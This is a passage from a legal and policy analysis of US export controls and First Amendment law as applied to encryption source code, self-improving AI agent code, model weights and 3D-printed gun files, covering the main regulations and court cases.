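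In October 2000, BXA extended the exception to object code, the ready-to-run form of a program, as long as it was compiled from eligible source code and the developer charged no more than the reasonable cost of copying and distribution (Federal Register, 2000). Until then, developers could post the source code of a free encryption program but couldn't be sure that the compiled version would be treated the same way.

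In 2011 BIS removed this object code from the EAR altogether. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), this would have "no effect on export control policy" because no regulation prevented people from making the software public, and once it was public anyone could download it. The same was true of public source code, but BIS kept that subject to the EAR, probably because the duty to give notice was attached to it. For more than five years, the regulations could therefore cover a program's source code but not the compiled program.

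The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely ended this mismatch in its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), which moved the provision on public source code from the licence exceptions, at § 740.13(e), to § 742.15(b). BIS described the duty to give notice as unchanged, but Skadden's *US Implements Regulation Changes for Encryption Products, Software and Technology* (2016) explains that giving notice now had a different legal effect. Once a developer had notified BIS and the NSA's coordinator for encryption requests, the code was no longer subject to the EAR, so the developer no longer had to meet the conditions of a licence exception.

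The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the last step in *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), a rule meant to reduce the burden on exporters while still meeting national security and foreign policy aims. Before the rule, code that merely called on encryption in another program often remained subject to the EAR until its author had emailed a notice, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS eliminates most reporting requirements for open source and mass market encryption*. The rule limited the notice requirement to "non-standard cryptography". The law firm Snell & Wilmer reports that BIS expected the change to cut the number of emails by 80 percent.

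### Why the government retreated

When the policy changed in 2000, BXA said it aimed to promote electronic commerce, protect privacy and give US companies new opportunities abroad, while also supporting law enforcement and national security. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption to protect card numbers and passwords, and this need had grown since 1996, when Clinton had already acknowledged the importance of civilian encryption. A US company that sold a secure product to Americans and a weaker one to everyone else was likely to lose sales.

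**Foreign competition** was one reason. In October 2000 BXA linked its changes directly to new European Union rules that eased encryption exports among 23 countries, and said it did not want US companies to be at a disadvantage. Surveys had also found hundreds of encryption products made outside the United States. The 1996 order had let the government legally disregard these products, but customers could still buy them.

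The computer industry pressed for looser rules throughout the 1990s. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) listed IBM, Sun Microsystems, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Citigroup among those who commented on the January 2000 rule. According to BXA, commenters commonly said that the rule was too complex, that the United States should match any European relaxation, and that exporters had to report too much. These comments show what the companies wanted, but they are weak evidence of what caused the main decision, because they came after it.

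Congress was also considering bills to loosen the controls. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, which would have removed licensing requirements for much of the encryption that was widely sold. The bill never became law, but the administration had a reason to act before Congress did. By writing the new policy itself, it could keep requirements for product review and reporting, as well as separate rules for foreign governments.

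These pressures explain why the government eased controls on commercial products better than they explain why it eased controls on public source code. Most software companies sold compiled programs and kept their source code secret, so they had less to gain from being allowed to publish it. Some did have an interest in open source, and BXA referred to the open-source approach when it explained the new exception. BXA also provided for "community" source code, which a company shares publicly while charging for commercial use.

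The lawsuits may better explain the treatment of source code. In May 1999, four months before the White House announced its new policy, a panel of a federal appeals court ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that licensing encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The January 2000 rule required developers of public code to notify the government but not to get its approval, which removed the part of the old system most open to a free-speech challenge. BXA did not list the lawsuits among its reasons, but an agency is unlikely to say during a case that it is changing a rule because it expects to lose.

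Commerce and foreign competition seem to best explain the general relaxation, and litigation probably explains much of the extra freedom that BXA gave to public source code. How much each mattered is uncertain, because the published rules contain the government's official reasons but not its internal debates. The government's key recovery plan had also failed commercially. By January 2000 companies could export strong encryption without promising to make products with key recovery, so the controls had lost one of their main purposes.

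After 2000, developers could publish encryption code worldwide if they emailed the government a notice, so the government gave up little control when it later removed the code from the EAR. The changes in 2011, 2016 and 2021 mostly simplified the paperwork.

### What a developer must do today

Suppose a team in Seattle posts an AI agent in a public repository and lets anyone redistribute it. The agent connects to a language model over TLS, the standard protocol for secure websites, and encrypts saved passwords with AES, a standard cipher.

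If the team publishes the agent's source code, it doesn't have to decide whether the agent counts as encryption software under ECCN 5D002. That can be hard to decide for a program whose main purpose is something else. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* warns that the definition is very broad and can include software that merely activates encryption in another product. If the agent is not encryption software, the ordinary exclusion for published software applies. If it is, § 742.15(b) excludes it, because the cryptography is standard. The team doesn't need a licence, a review or an email to the government in either case.

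Paragraph (b) of the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* keeps published 5D002 software subject to the EAR, except for object code whose source code meets the criteria in § 742.15(b). Read alone, the paragraph would leave the source code itself under control. The exception for source code is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, which states that public encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, provided that the developer gives any required notice.

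The team can also post a compiled version of the agent, but it cannot rely on § 742.15(b) if it keeps the source code private. The agent may still fall outside the EAR if it meets the criteria for a mass-market product, broadly one that is generally available to the public and that customers can install without much help. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR* gives the example of a free smartphone app, which is outside the EAR once the developer has classified it as a mass-market item and filed a report. Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021) notes that the 2021 rule abolished the report for many mass-market products, so the developer should check whether it still needs to file one.

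The same BIS guidance still describes an email notification as necessary for public encryption source code in general, which does not reflect the 2021 change. The regulation, which is the better authority, requires the email only for non-standard cryptography.

**Non-standard cryptography.** Suppose the team adds a cipher of its own design, which copies of the agent use to message each other. The EAR define non-standard cryptography as an implementation that incorporates or uses "proprietary or unpublished cryptographic functionality". This includes methods that no recognised international standards body has adopted and that have not "otherwise been published".

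The Linux Foundation argues that non-standard cryptography is rare in open-source projects, because posting the code also publishes the method. On that reading, the Seattle team's cipher would stop being non-standard as soon as the repository became public. The wording of the definition gives the argument some support, but if every published cipher counted as standard, the notice requirement would rarely apply, since it covers only public source code. The clearest remaining case would be public code that calls a secret cipher in a closed component. If the Seattle agent relied on such a component, the team would have to send the notice even though all its own code was open.

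Sending the notice takes almost no effort, so a team in doubt would do well to send it. The email goes to BIS and to the encryption request coordinator, whose address is at the NSA. It must contain the internet address of the source code or a copy of it. Neither agency has to approve anything, and § 742.15(b) sets no waiting period.

For an agent that rewrites itself, sending the code's address is much easier than sending a copy. A team that has sent a copy must send another each time the cryptographic functions change, while a team that has sent the address needs to write again only if the code moves. If a self-improvement loop revised the cipher fifty times and uploaded every version to the repository, the first team would have to send fifty more copies and the second would not need to write again.

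Posting code without a required notice could be an unlicensed export. For example, a loop might add non-standard cryptography to an agent that had used only standard methods, and the team might post the result without noticing. § 742.15(b) would not release the new code, so it would remain subject to the EAR. The developers would presumably be responsible for checking each version before release, even though a model wrote it.

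### What the government kept

BIS still requires a licence to export most unpublished 5D002 software to any country except Canada, unless an exception applies. License Exception ENC covers most encryption exports, but its conditions depend on the product and the recipient. Mass-market products have the easiest terms. BIS applies closer controls to unpublished source code, customised products, cryptanalysis (code-breaking) products and tools for breaking into networks.

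If the code of a private version of the Seattle agent fell under 5D002, the team could send the source code to any customer in a group of favoured countries, including European Union members, once the Bureau of Industry and Security had classified it, according to the bureau's guidance. Elsewhere the team could send it to private customers but not to government bodies, and the exception does not cover embargoed destinations. A Brazilian company could receive the code under the exception, for example, but the team would have to apply for a licence or a broader licensing arrangement to send it to a Brazilian ministry. If the team put the same code in its public repository, with notice if necessary, both could download it.

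BIS restricts technical information about non-standard cryptography more tightly, allowing exports under the exception only to recipients in the favoured countries. A company that keeps a new cipher secret may therefore need a licence to explain it to a private customer in Brazil, even though it could publish the design for everyone.

BIS has also kept the 1996 legal theory that the government controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information" and not for any informational value. The theory is still in the introduction to § 742.15. BIS has exempted almost all published encryption code from the controls by regulation. To bring that code back under control, it would have to amend the regulation and defend the theory in court again.

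## Does the First Amendment protect the publication of code?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. In the 1990s the engineer Philip Karn and two professors, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, relied on it to challenge the encryption rules. Courts now mostly accept that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but courts disagree about how far the government may control code because of what it does. No appeals court ruling now in force decides whether Commerce may require a licence before someone posts source code online.

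### The competing tests

A rule's chances in court depend heavily on which test the judges apply.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Prior restraint | People need official approval before they speak | Clear limits on the official's discretion, and fast, fair procedures |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule targets what speech communicates | A compelling interest that a less restrictive rule would not serve |
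| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule burdens speech but targets something else, such as what code does | An important interest, and little more restriction of speech than that interest requires |
| Rational basis | The rule does not burden speech or another fundamental right | A reasonable link between the rule and a legitimate aim |

The procedures for prior restraints come mainly from Freedman v. Maryland (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state system that made cinemas submit films to censors before showing them. An agency that licenses speech must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to review the decision promptly. The agency must also start the court case and prove that the government may suppress the speech. Supreme Court justices have since disagreed about whether this last requirement applies to every licence.

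In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Court held that a city's permit system for large events in public parks did not need Freedman's procedures because it took no account of what speakers said. The city still needed clear standards and effective court review. Commerce would probably cite Thomas to argue that a licence based on what code does is exempt from the full Freedman procedures. A developer could reply that a park permit allocates limited space, whereas an export licence would determine whether anyone may publish the code at all.

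### Karn v. Department of State

Karn sued in September 1995, after the State Department twice rejected his appeals over the disk of code from *Applied Cryptography*. He argued that the disk contained speech, since people could read the code and its comments, and that it was arbitrary to control the disk but not the book.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey ruled for the government without a trial. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing whether the disk belonged on the Munitions List, but both sides agreed that this bar did not cover constitutional claims. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code, then applied the intermediate scrutiny test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. The government's concern was that foreign intelligence targets would encrypt their messages,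 which was unrelated to the ideas on the disk.

Karn pointed out that foreigners could already get the same code from the book and the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to weigh it. If other judges did the same, Commerce could defend a control on public code without proving that the control kept the code from anyone.

The ruling has little authority, however, because a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because Commerce had taken over the controls, and it did not reach the constitutional issues (*Philip R. Karn, Jr. v. U.S. Department of State*, 1997). After the January 2000 rules freed code like his, Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot. In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) wrote that this was less satisfying than a win but gave him what he wanted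 in practice.

### Bernstein v. Department of Justice

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and two C programs, and later rewrote the programs as instructions in English. The State Department at first told him he needed a licence to export any of these. In June 1995, after he sued, it said the paper was not subject to export controls.

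Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a protest. The government controlled the export of encryption software but not of one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and Snuffle showed how to build a cipher around a hash function. His source code took up less than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

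The trial judge, Marilyn Patel, sided with Bernstein against the State Department's rules in 1996 and the Commerce Department's in 1997. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her judgment two to one. Judge Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.

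The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot use source code until someone compiles it, and that programmers also write it for people to read. More importantly, she rejected the idea that even a small amount of "direct functionality" could remove all constitutional protection.

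Fletcher then examined Commerce's licensing process, in which officials judged each application case by case against national security and foreign policy interests. This left them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, but the President had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the agency, but the agency only had to decide "within a reasonable time", and the applicant could not then go to court. She concluded that the system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

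Judge Nelson dissented. He reasoned that because most people export encryption code to use it, the rules restricted conduct and only occasionally affected speech. He would have rejected Bernstein's facial challenge, which attacked the rules as a whole, but let him argue that they were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work. Judge Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but acknowledged that Nelson had a valid point about the code's function, and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

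The majority's decision was narrower than people often suppose. Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive, expressed no opinion on object code, and did not decide whether the rules targeted the content of speech.

More importantly, the opinion is no longer in force. In September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew it and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. The rehearing never took place. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and in April the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel.

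Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge the remaining rules. According to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a government lawyer told Patel at a hearing in October 2002 that the government would not enforce several of them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that she ruled against Bernstein in July 2003 for lack of standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle him to sue. McCullagh (2003), reporting the end of the case that October, linked the dismissal to the government's assurances.

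Bernstein's supporters counted four court decisions in his favour, but the Ninth Circuit withdrew the only one from an appeals court. Lawyers can still use Fletcher's reasoning in that opinion, which is the fullest judicial analysis of export licences for source code. But no court has to follow it, even within the Ninth Circuit.

### Junger v. Daley

Junger taught law at Case Western in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its encryption controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely, but an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained the controlled code. Junger did not apply for a licence and instead challenged the rules as a whole. The trial judge ruled that the function of encryption code overshadowed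 any expression in it.

In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (Martin, 2000). Chief Judge Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. He compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He said a court should consider the code's function later, when it weighs the government's reasons for controlling the code.

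Martin described that later stage as intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them directly and materially. He accepted that national security can outweigh free speech but found too little evidence in the record to say whether it did here. Because Commerce had just amended the rules, he sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Junger could still challenge them.

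The Sixth Circuit therefore ruled that source code is protected speech without striking down any export control. Its ruling still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger himself called it the leading case on the point. Martin and Richey both treated intermediate scrutiny as the relevant test, but Richey accepted the President's judgement even though the code was already abroad, while Martin wanted proof that the control would work. That difference could decide a case about widely copied agent code.

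### Bans on what code does

The government has done better with laws that ban a function and leave a court to decide whether someone broke them. Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans distributing tools for defeating digital protections on copyrighted works. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code can merit First Amendment protection but upheld an order against the posting. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what DeCSS did, not the information it conveyed to readers.

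The order also covered links to other sites that offered DeCSS. The trial judge had worried that a blanket ban would deter ordinary linking, so he required proof that a person knew what was on the other site and linked to it in order to spread the program. A ban on agent code would raise the same problem for people who link to a foreign repository, for instance in a news story.

The Supreme Court's decision in TikTok v. Garland (January 2025) also helps the government. The Court upheld a law that would ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, and they applied intermediate scrutiny. They found that the aim of stopping China from collecting data on some 170 million American users was unrelated to the content of speech on the app, and they gave substantial weight to the government's national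 security judgement. But they stressed that the ruling was narrow. The case concerned foreign control of a company, not the publication of code, and Congress had written the law itself. A court might defer less to an agency rule based on thinner evidence.

The government can sometimes win even when a rule depends on what people say. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups. But the ban applied only to work done in coordination with those groups, which the Court distinguished from independent speech. The decision would therefore help Commerce much more in restricting private assistance to a named foreign laboratory than in restricting a post that anyone can read.

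In February 2026 the Third Circuit added a requirement that could defeat some developers' claims before a court considers any of these tests. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about gun files, Judge Krause (2026) wrote that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The publisher lost because its complaint did not include enough facts about the code to show that the First Amendment covered it. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) identified some benefit for technology companies, since the court had accepted that code can be speech. The Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) called the new test an obstacle. In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether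 code that communicates is covered without such proof, and said that the appeals courts were split.

### Agent code that people write

Human-written agent code has the best claim to protection. Researchers publish it with their papers so that others can check and extend their methods. Bernstein gave similar evidence about cryptographers. The Darwin Gödel Machine's code, for example, shows exactly how the program picks a parent agent and decides which new agents to keep. Under Junger, a court would probably accept such code as speech on that basis. In the Third Circuit, a developer would be wise to explain in the complaint who reads the code and what they learn from it.

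Fletcher stressed that a computer cannot use source code until someone compiles it. This argument applies less well to agents than to Snuffle, because programmers write many agents in Python, and a user can start a Python program with a single command. Her broader argument, that code is still expression even though it also performs a function, does not depend on compilation.

The prompts inside an agent may have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than the code around them. Fletcher thought that Bernstein's English instructions were, if anything, closer to the core of the First Amendment than his programs. She also predicted that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not give the government unlimited power to restrain speech in advance. Commerce could argue that a prompt is addressed to a machine, but this would be less convincing for a prompt that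 researchers publish as a new technique than for one inside a private product.

A publisher could convince a court that the First Amendment covers its code and still lose the case. If Commerce wrote a rule about what agents can do, the court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government would need to identify a harm. The Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark gains are evidence that its method works, but a judge who followed Martin would also require Commerce to show that publishing such methods threatens national security and that its rule would reduce the threat.

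### Model weights

Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads code. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* contends that weights generally express nothing. On this view, a law may restrict the transmission of weights because of the dangerous capabilities they provide, as courts have repeatedly allowed even for source code.

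This is the strongest argument against treating a rule on model weights as a rule on speech, and it probably holds for most downloads. Someone who installs an open-weight model to summarise documents wants a working tool and learns nothing from the weights themselves. Several replies are possible, some stronger than others.

Another Lawfare essay argues that large language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech", so courts should apply strict scrutiny. The essay concedes that the point is contestable. The argument seems too broad, because a spam filter is also trained on people's writing and few would call its settings speech.

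A narrower reply is that some people do use weights to communicate. A research team may release a small model so that others can examine how it stores facts or why it makes a certain mistake. The weights are part of the scientific result, much like a dataset, and the team could describe what the Third Circuit called an "actual or intended expressive use". This argument would protect some research releases better than a company's general-purpose model.

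The precedents support a ban on code with a dangerous function better than a licensing system in which officials decide who may publish. Corley, the main appellate decision upholding a restriction on posting source code because of its function, concerned a ban. The Ninth Circuit panel ruled against a licensing requirement, though the court later withdrew the panel's opinion.

If Commerce controlled weights as technology, and so as a kind of information, a developer could also challenge any government claim that weights convey no information. President Clinton avoided this problem for encryption software by forbidding Commerce to treat it as technology. The argument would be awkward for the government in court but not decisive, because a regulatory definition does not determine what the Constitution protects.

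In October 2026, Vagle argued in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, those protections would presumably be clear criteria, a fixed deadline, prompt court review and a requirement that the government justify any refusal.

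There is a good practical reason to accept Vagle's conclusion. If the agency includes the safeguards and courts later decide that weights are not speech, it will have lost some time and flexibility. If it leaves them out and courts decide that weights are speech, it could lose the entire licensing system.

Someone who agrees with Rozenshtein might point to three problems with the safeguards, but all three seem manageable. Officials may need months to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a deadline can allow for that as long as it is fixed. A court case could expose secret evidence, but judges can examine it in private. An agency that adopts speech procedures may encourage judges to treat weights as speech, though it can state that it is conceding nothing. The objection also has little force if one licence covers both weights and source code, because the source code would bring the First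 Amendment into the case anyway.

A separate argument, based on sanctions law, does not depend on whether weights are speech. Congress has barred the President from using emergency economic powers to control "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech has argued that Anthropic's Fable model and its replies qualify. But as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, the EAR have no such limit. They do exclude published software, which in the essay's view serves similar First Amendment values, but BIS can amend that exclusion.

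### Code that an agent writes for itself

An agent that rewrites its own program may produce ordinary source code that any programmer can read, but no person wrote it. Courts have barely begun to consider such material. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (May 2025), a federal trial judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's replies were speech. The Lawfare essay on safety laws argues that AI output is generally not protected human expression.

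That argument matters less because, in practice, the person claiming the right would be someone who wants to publish or read the code, not the agent. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without considering whether the foreign governments behind it had any free-speech rights. By analogy, a researcher in Boston could claim a right to read an agent's code, whoever or whatever wrote it. A researcher in Beijing probably could not, but a rule against posting code on a public website would affect both.

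A developer's First Amendment claim is strongest when a person has selected and explained the code. Suppose a team runs 80 rounds of self-improvement, reads the results, and publishes three versions with notes on why each change helped. The team is using the code to make a scientific point. If the program instead uploads every version automatically and no one looks at them, the team would struggle to show any expressive use. Commerce might face less legal risk in restricting that kind of upload than in restricting the annotated release, even if some of the files were identical.

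A rule limited to machine-written code would be hard to apply, because many programs mix lines written by people and by models, and the text does not show which lines came from which. If the rule covered both kinds of code, its treatment of human-written code would probably determine whether it survived a challenge to the whole rule.

### Licences, notice duties and bans

A duty to notify the government looks least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, provided that the developer may post at once. The official has no power to refuse, so the dangers that concerned the Supreme Court in Freedman hardly arise. Bernstein's lawyers still argued in January 2000 that the new encryption notice requirement was unconstitutional, because nobody had to notify the government before publishing the same code on paper. Patel ruled on standing and did not decide that argument. Requiring developers to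 give their names could also burden anonymous speech, and a waiting period would make the duty more like a licence.

A ban on a defined function is riskier, but the government could defend it under Corley. The ban would need to describe the function clearly enough for developers to tell what was illegal, and a court would decide whether a particular program broke the rule. A ban can restrict more speech than a licence, since nobody can get permission, yet it may be easier to defend. Fletcher quoted the Supreme Court, which had explained in an earlier case that the government may sometimes prohibit a manner of speaking outright even where it could not make the same speech depend on an official's unlimited discretion.

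A pure ban would be unusual for Commerce, however, because export controls normally forbid an export unless BIS approves it. If BIS banned self-improving agents but considered exceptions case by case, a court could treat the ban as a licensing system.

A licence requirement for posting source code is the most vulnerable of the three to a First Amendment challenge. Commerce could fix some of the faults Fletcher found if it set narrow criteria and a firm deadline for every stage. Court review would be harder to provide because ECRA exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies. Developers can still bring constitutional claims, but Congress might have to amend the law to give them the prompt review that Freedman requires. A licence requirement for weights alone would be easier to defend, but the lack of the same safeguards would put it at risk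 if a court decided that weights were speech.

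## Why do gun files posted online remain controlled?

Apart from some encryption code, files for making guns are the only published software that the Commerce Department singles out for control. BIS added this control, § 734.7(c) of the EAR, in January 2020 as it took over export controls on most civilian firearms from the State Department. State's rules had required approval to post a controlled gun file online, whereas under the ordinary Commerce rule, posting the file would have ended the control. BIS wrote § 734.7(c) to keep posted files controlled after the transfer, but limited it to files that a machine can use more or less directly.

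### The Liberator files

Defense Distributed, a non-profit company in Texas, began posting gun files in 2012, including plans for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. The company later sold a small computer-controlled mill for cutting metal parts. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit explained in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016) that these tools let people with little skill make untraceable guns without serial numbers. Americans could legally make such guns for their own use, so the case was about giving the files to the rest of the world.

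On May 8, 2013, the State Department asked the company to take the files down. It argued that they were technical data about weapons, that posting them where foreigners could download them was an export, and that the company should have gotten approval first. The company removed the files and asked the department to rule on whether they were controlled. The department took nearly two years to answer. According to Lawfare, it decided that six of the original files were controlled.

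By then people had downloaded the files hundreds of thousands of times, and in 2016 copies were still on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction that would have let it post files while the case continued. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused, two to one, without deciding whether the files were speech or whether posting them was an export. Judge Davis reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive the company of its rights for a time, while wrongly granting it would leave the files on foreign websites "essentially forever".

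The company replied that the files were already on those websites. Davis answered that an injunction would also let the company release new files, including instructions for milling the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle. The receiver holds the other parts together, and federal law treats it as the firearm. His is a strong argument for controlling files that nobody has posted yet, but a much weaker one for controlling the Liberator files. Judge Jones, dissenting, called the approval requirement a prior restraint and noted that in nearly forty years of munitions controls, State had never before enforced its rules against an internet posting.

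### The settlement and the move to Commerce

The government had told the courts that free access to the files could help assassins, terrorist groups and embargoed countries, as the federal trial court in Seattle recalled in *State of Washington v. United States*. In April 2018 it was still arguing that printed guns threatened world peace and national security, but it settled later that month. According to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019), the State Department agreed to change the Munitions List temporarily so that the company could distribute the files at once, and to send it a letter authorising publication.

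Defense Distributed put files back online for a few days in July 2018. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, and the court blocked the change that summer. Defense Distributed then sold copies to Americans by mail. The court set the change aside in November 2019.

Meanwhile, State and Commerce were working to transfer export control of most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns permanently to Commerce. The 2018 proposal from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no special rule for published files. BIS received nearly 3,000 comments, many of which warned about 3D printing. In the final rule, *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), BIS conceded that printed guns had little military value. But it concluded that unlimited access to the files would help gun traffickers and hostile groups, and it added § 734.7(c).

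Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued on the day the rules came out. They considered Commerce's control too weak and objected that the public had been given no chance to comment on the new clause. In March 2020, three days before the rules took effect, a Seattle judge ordered State to keep control of the gun files.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed that order in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), again two to one. It held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing State's decision to take an item off the Munitions List, and had exempted Commerce's work under ECRA from the statute the states relied on. The files came under Commerce's control on May 26, 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021).

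The states wanted a stricter rule, so they had no reason to argue that § 734.7(c) violated free speech. The company's own case against State had ended in the settlement. The litigation therefore left open whether the Constitution allows Commerce to require a licence to post these files.

### What § 734.7(c) covers

A published file remains controlled only if it meets all four conditions below. G-code lists movements for a machine to carry out, and AMF is a format for describing an object to a 3D printer.

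| Condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The file is for producing a firearm, frame or receiver under ECCN 0A501, 0A506, 0A507 or 0A509 | Separate magazines and barrels; shotguns under 0A502; machine guns, which State still controls |
| Someone makes it available by posting it on the internet | Books and library copies |
| It is in an electronic format, such as AMF or G-code | Printed drawings and instructions |
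| It is ready for insertion into a machine that uses it to make the gun, frame or receiver | Articles, sketches and designs that still need real work |

The clause applies only to posting files online. A US gun maker that privately sends an unpublished design to a factory in Germany needs a licence under the ordinary rules, whatever the format. The same rules cover a seller who advertises files online and emails them to foreign buyers. Americans can pass files to each other by hand or by mail, because the EAR do not regulate transfers between US persons inside the country.

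BIS kept the clause narrow partly because ECRA tells Commerce to focus its controls on items that could pose a serious national security threat. BIS also did not want to regulate the books on making guns that libraries already held. It attributed the harm to the internet, which lets people distribute files easily and without a trace. It based the list of parts on the definition of a firearm in domestic gun law.

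The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also considered the First Amendment. It argued that it was restricting only "functional" files, which can make a machine produce a gun, and that people remained free to discuss the ideas in them. This resembles the 1996 theory about encryption software, but BIS applied it to a much smaller class of material. The argument is stronger for G-code than for a design file that an engineer might open on a screen and study.

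Design files have caused the most trouble. According to *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, an article by the gun control advocacy group Everytown, the states warned that anyone could post a computer-aided design (CAD) file beside a link to free software that converts it into machine instructions. On a literal reading, a file that must first be converted is not "ready for insertion".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered this in its guidance, *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021). Under that guidance, a CAD file is covered if a program can convert it into executable code for a gun with little or no extra input from the user. This reading deals with the states' example, but it stretches the wording of the regulation. The guidance is not law, and a court might well hold BIS to the regulation's text. Everytown would have deleted the words "ready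 for insertion" from the clause. The clause would then cover many more designs, and BIS would find it harder to claim that it restricts only what files do.

Until April 2024, § 734.7(c) named only ECCN 0A501. BIS amended it that month because it was moving semi-automatic rifles and pistols into new entries. Without the new numbers, the clause would probably have stopped covering files for many common guns. BIS revised its firearms rules again in September 2025, according to the Federal Register, but the clause still named the same four entries in August 2026.

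### Licences, compliance and enforcement

Anyone who wants to post a covered file needs a licence first, and BIS's stated policy is to refuse. BIS reasons that a public posting reaches every country, including those under embargo, and everyone on its lists of barred recipients. No licence exception applies, so in practice the requirement is close to a ban.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its guidance that a gun file remains controlled no matter how long it has been online or how many people have downloaded it. Even if BIS licensed one person to post a file, anyone else who reposted it would need a separate licence.

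A website does not need a licence if its operator knows that everyone downloading the files is in the United States or Canada, is not a national of any other country and is not on a list of barred recipients. US permanent residents and protected groups also qualify under the guidance. Asking visitors to tick a box is not enough. Defense Distributed, the company at the centre of the dispute, reopened its file library in 2020 as a paid service for vetted users, which allowed it to keep distributing files in the United States.

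There is little public evidence about enforcement. No well-known penalty case rests on § 734.7(c), but BIS can settle a matter with a warning, and a website that deletes a file after a phone call leaves no public record. The rule may also deter companies from hosting the files, since the criminal penalties are severe.

The evidence on availability is clearer, and it shows that the control has not kept printable guns out of foreign hands. After the State Department's 2013 letter, the Liberator files came down from one website but remained elsewhere on the internet. Newer designs have also come from outside the United States. The main designer of the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine whose plans appeared online in 2020, lived in Germany, and rebels in Myanmar have built and used the gun. The control can still make files harder to find and keep some American designers from publishing.

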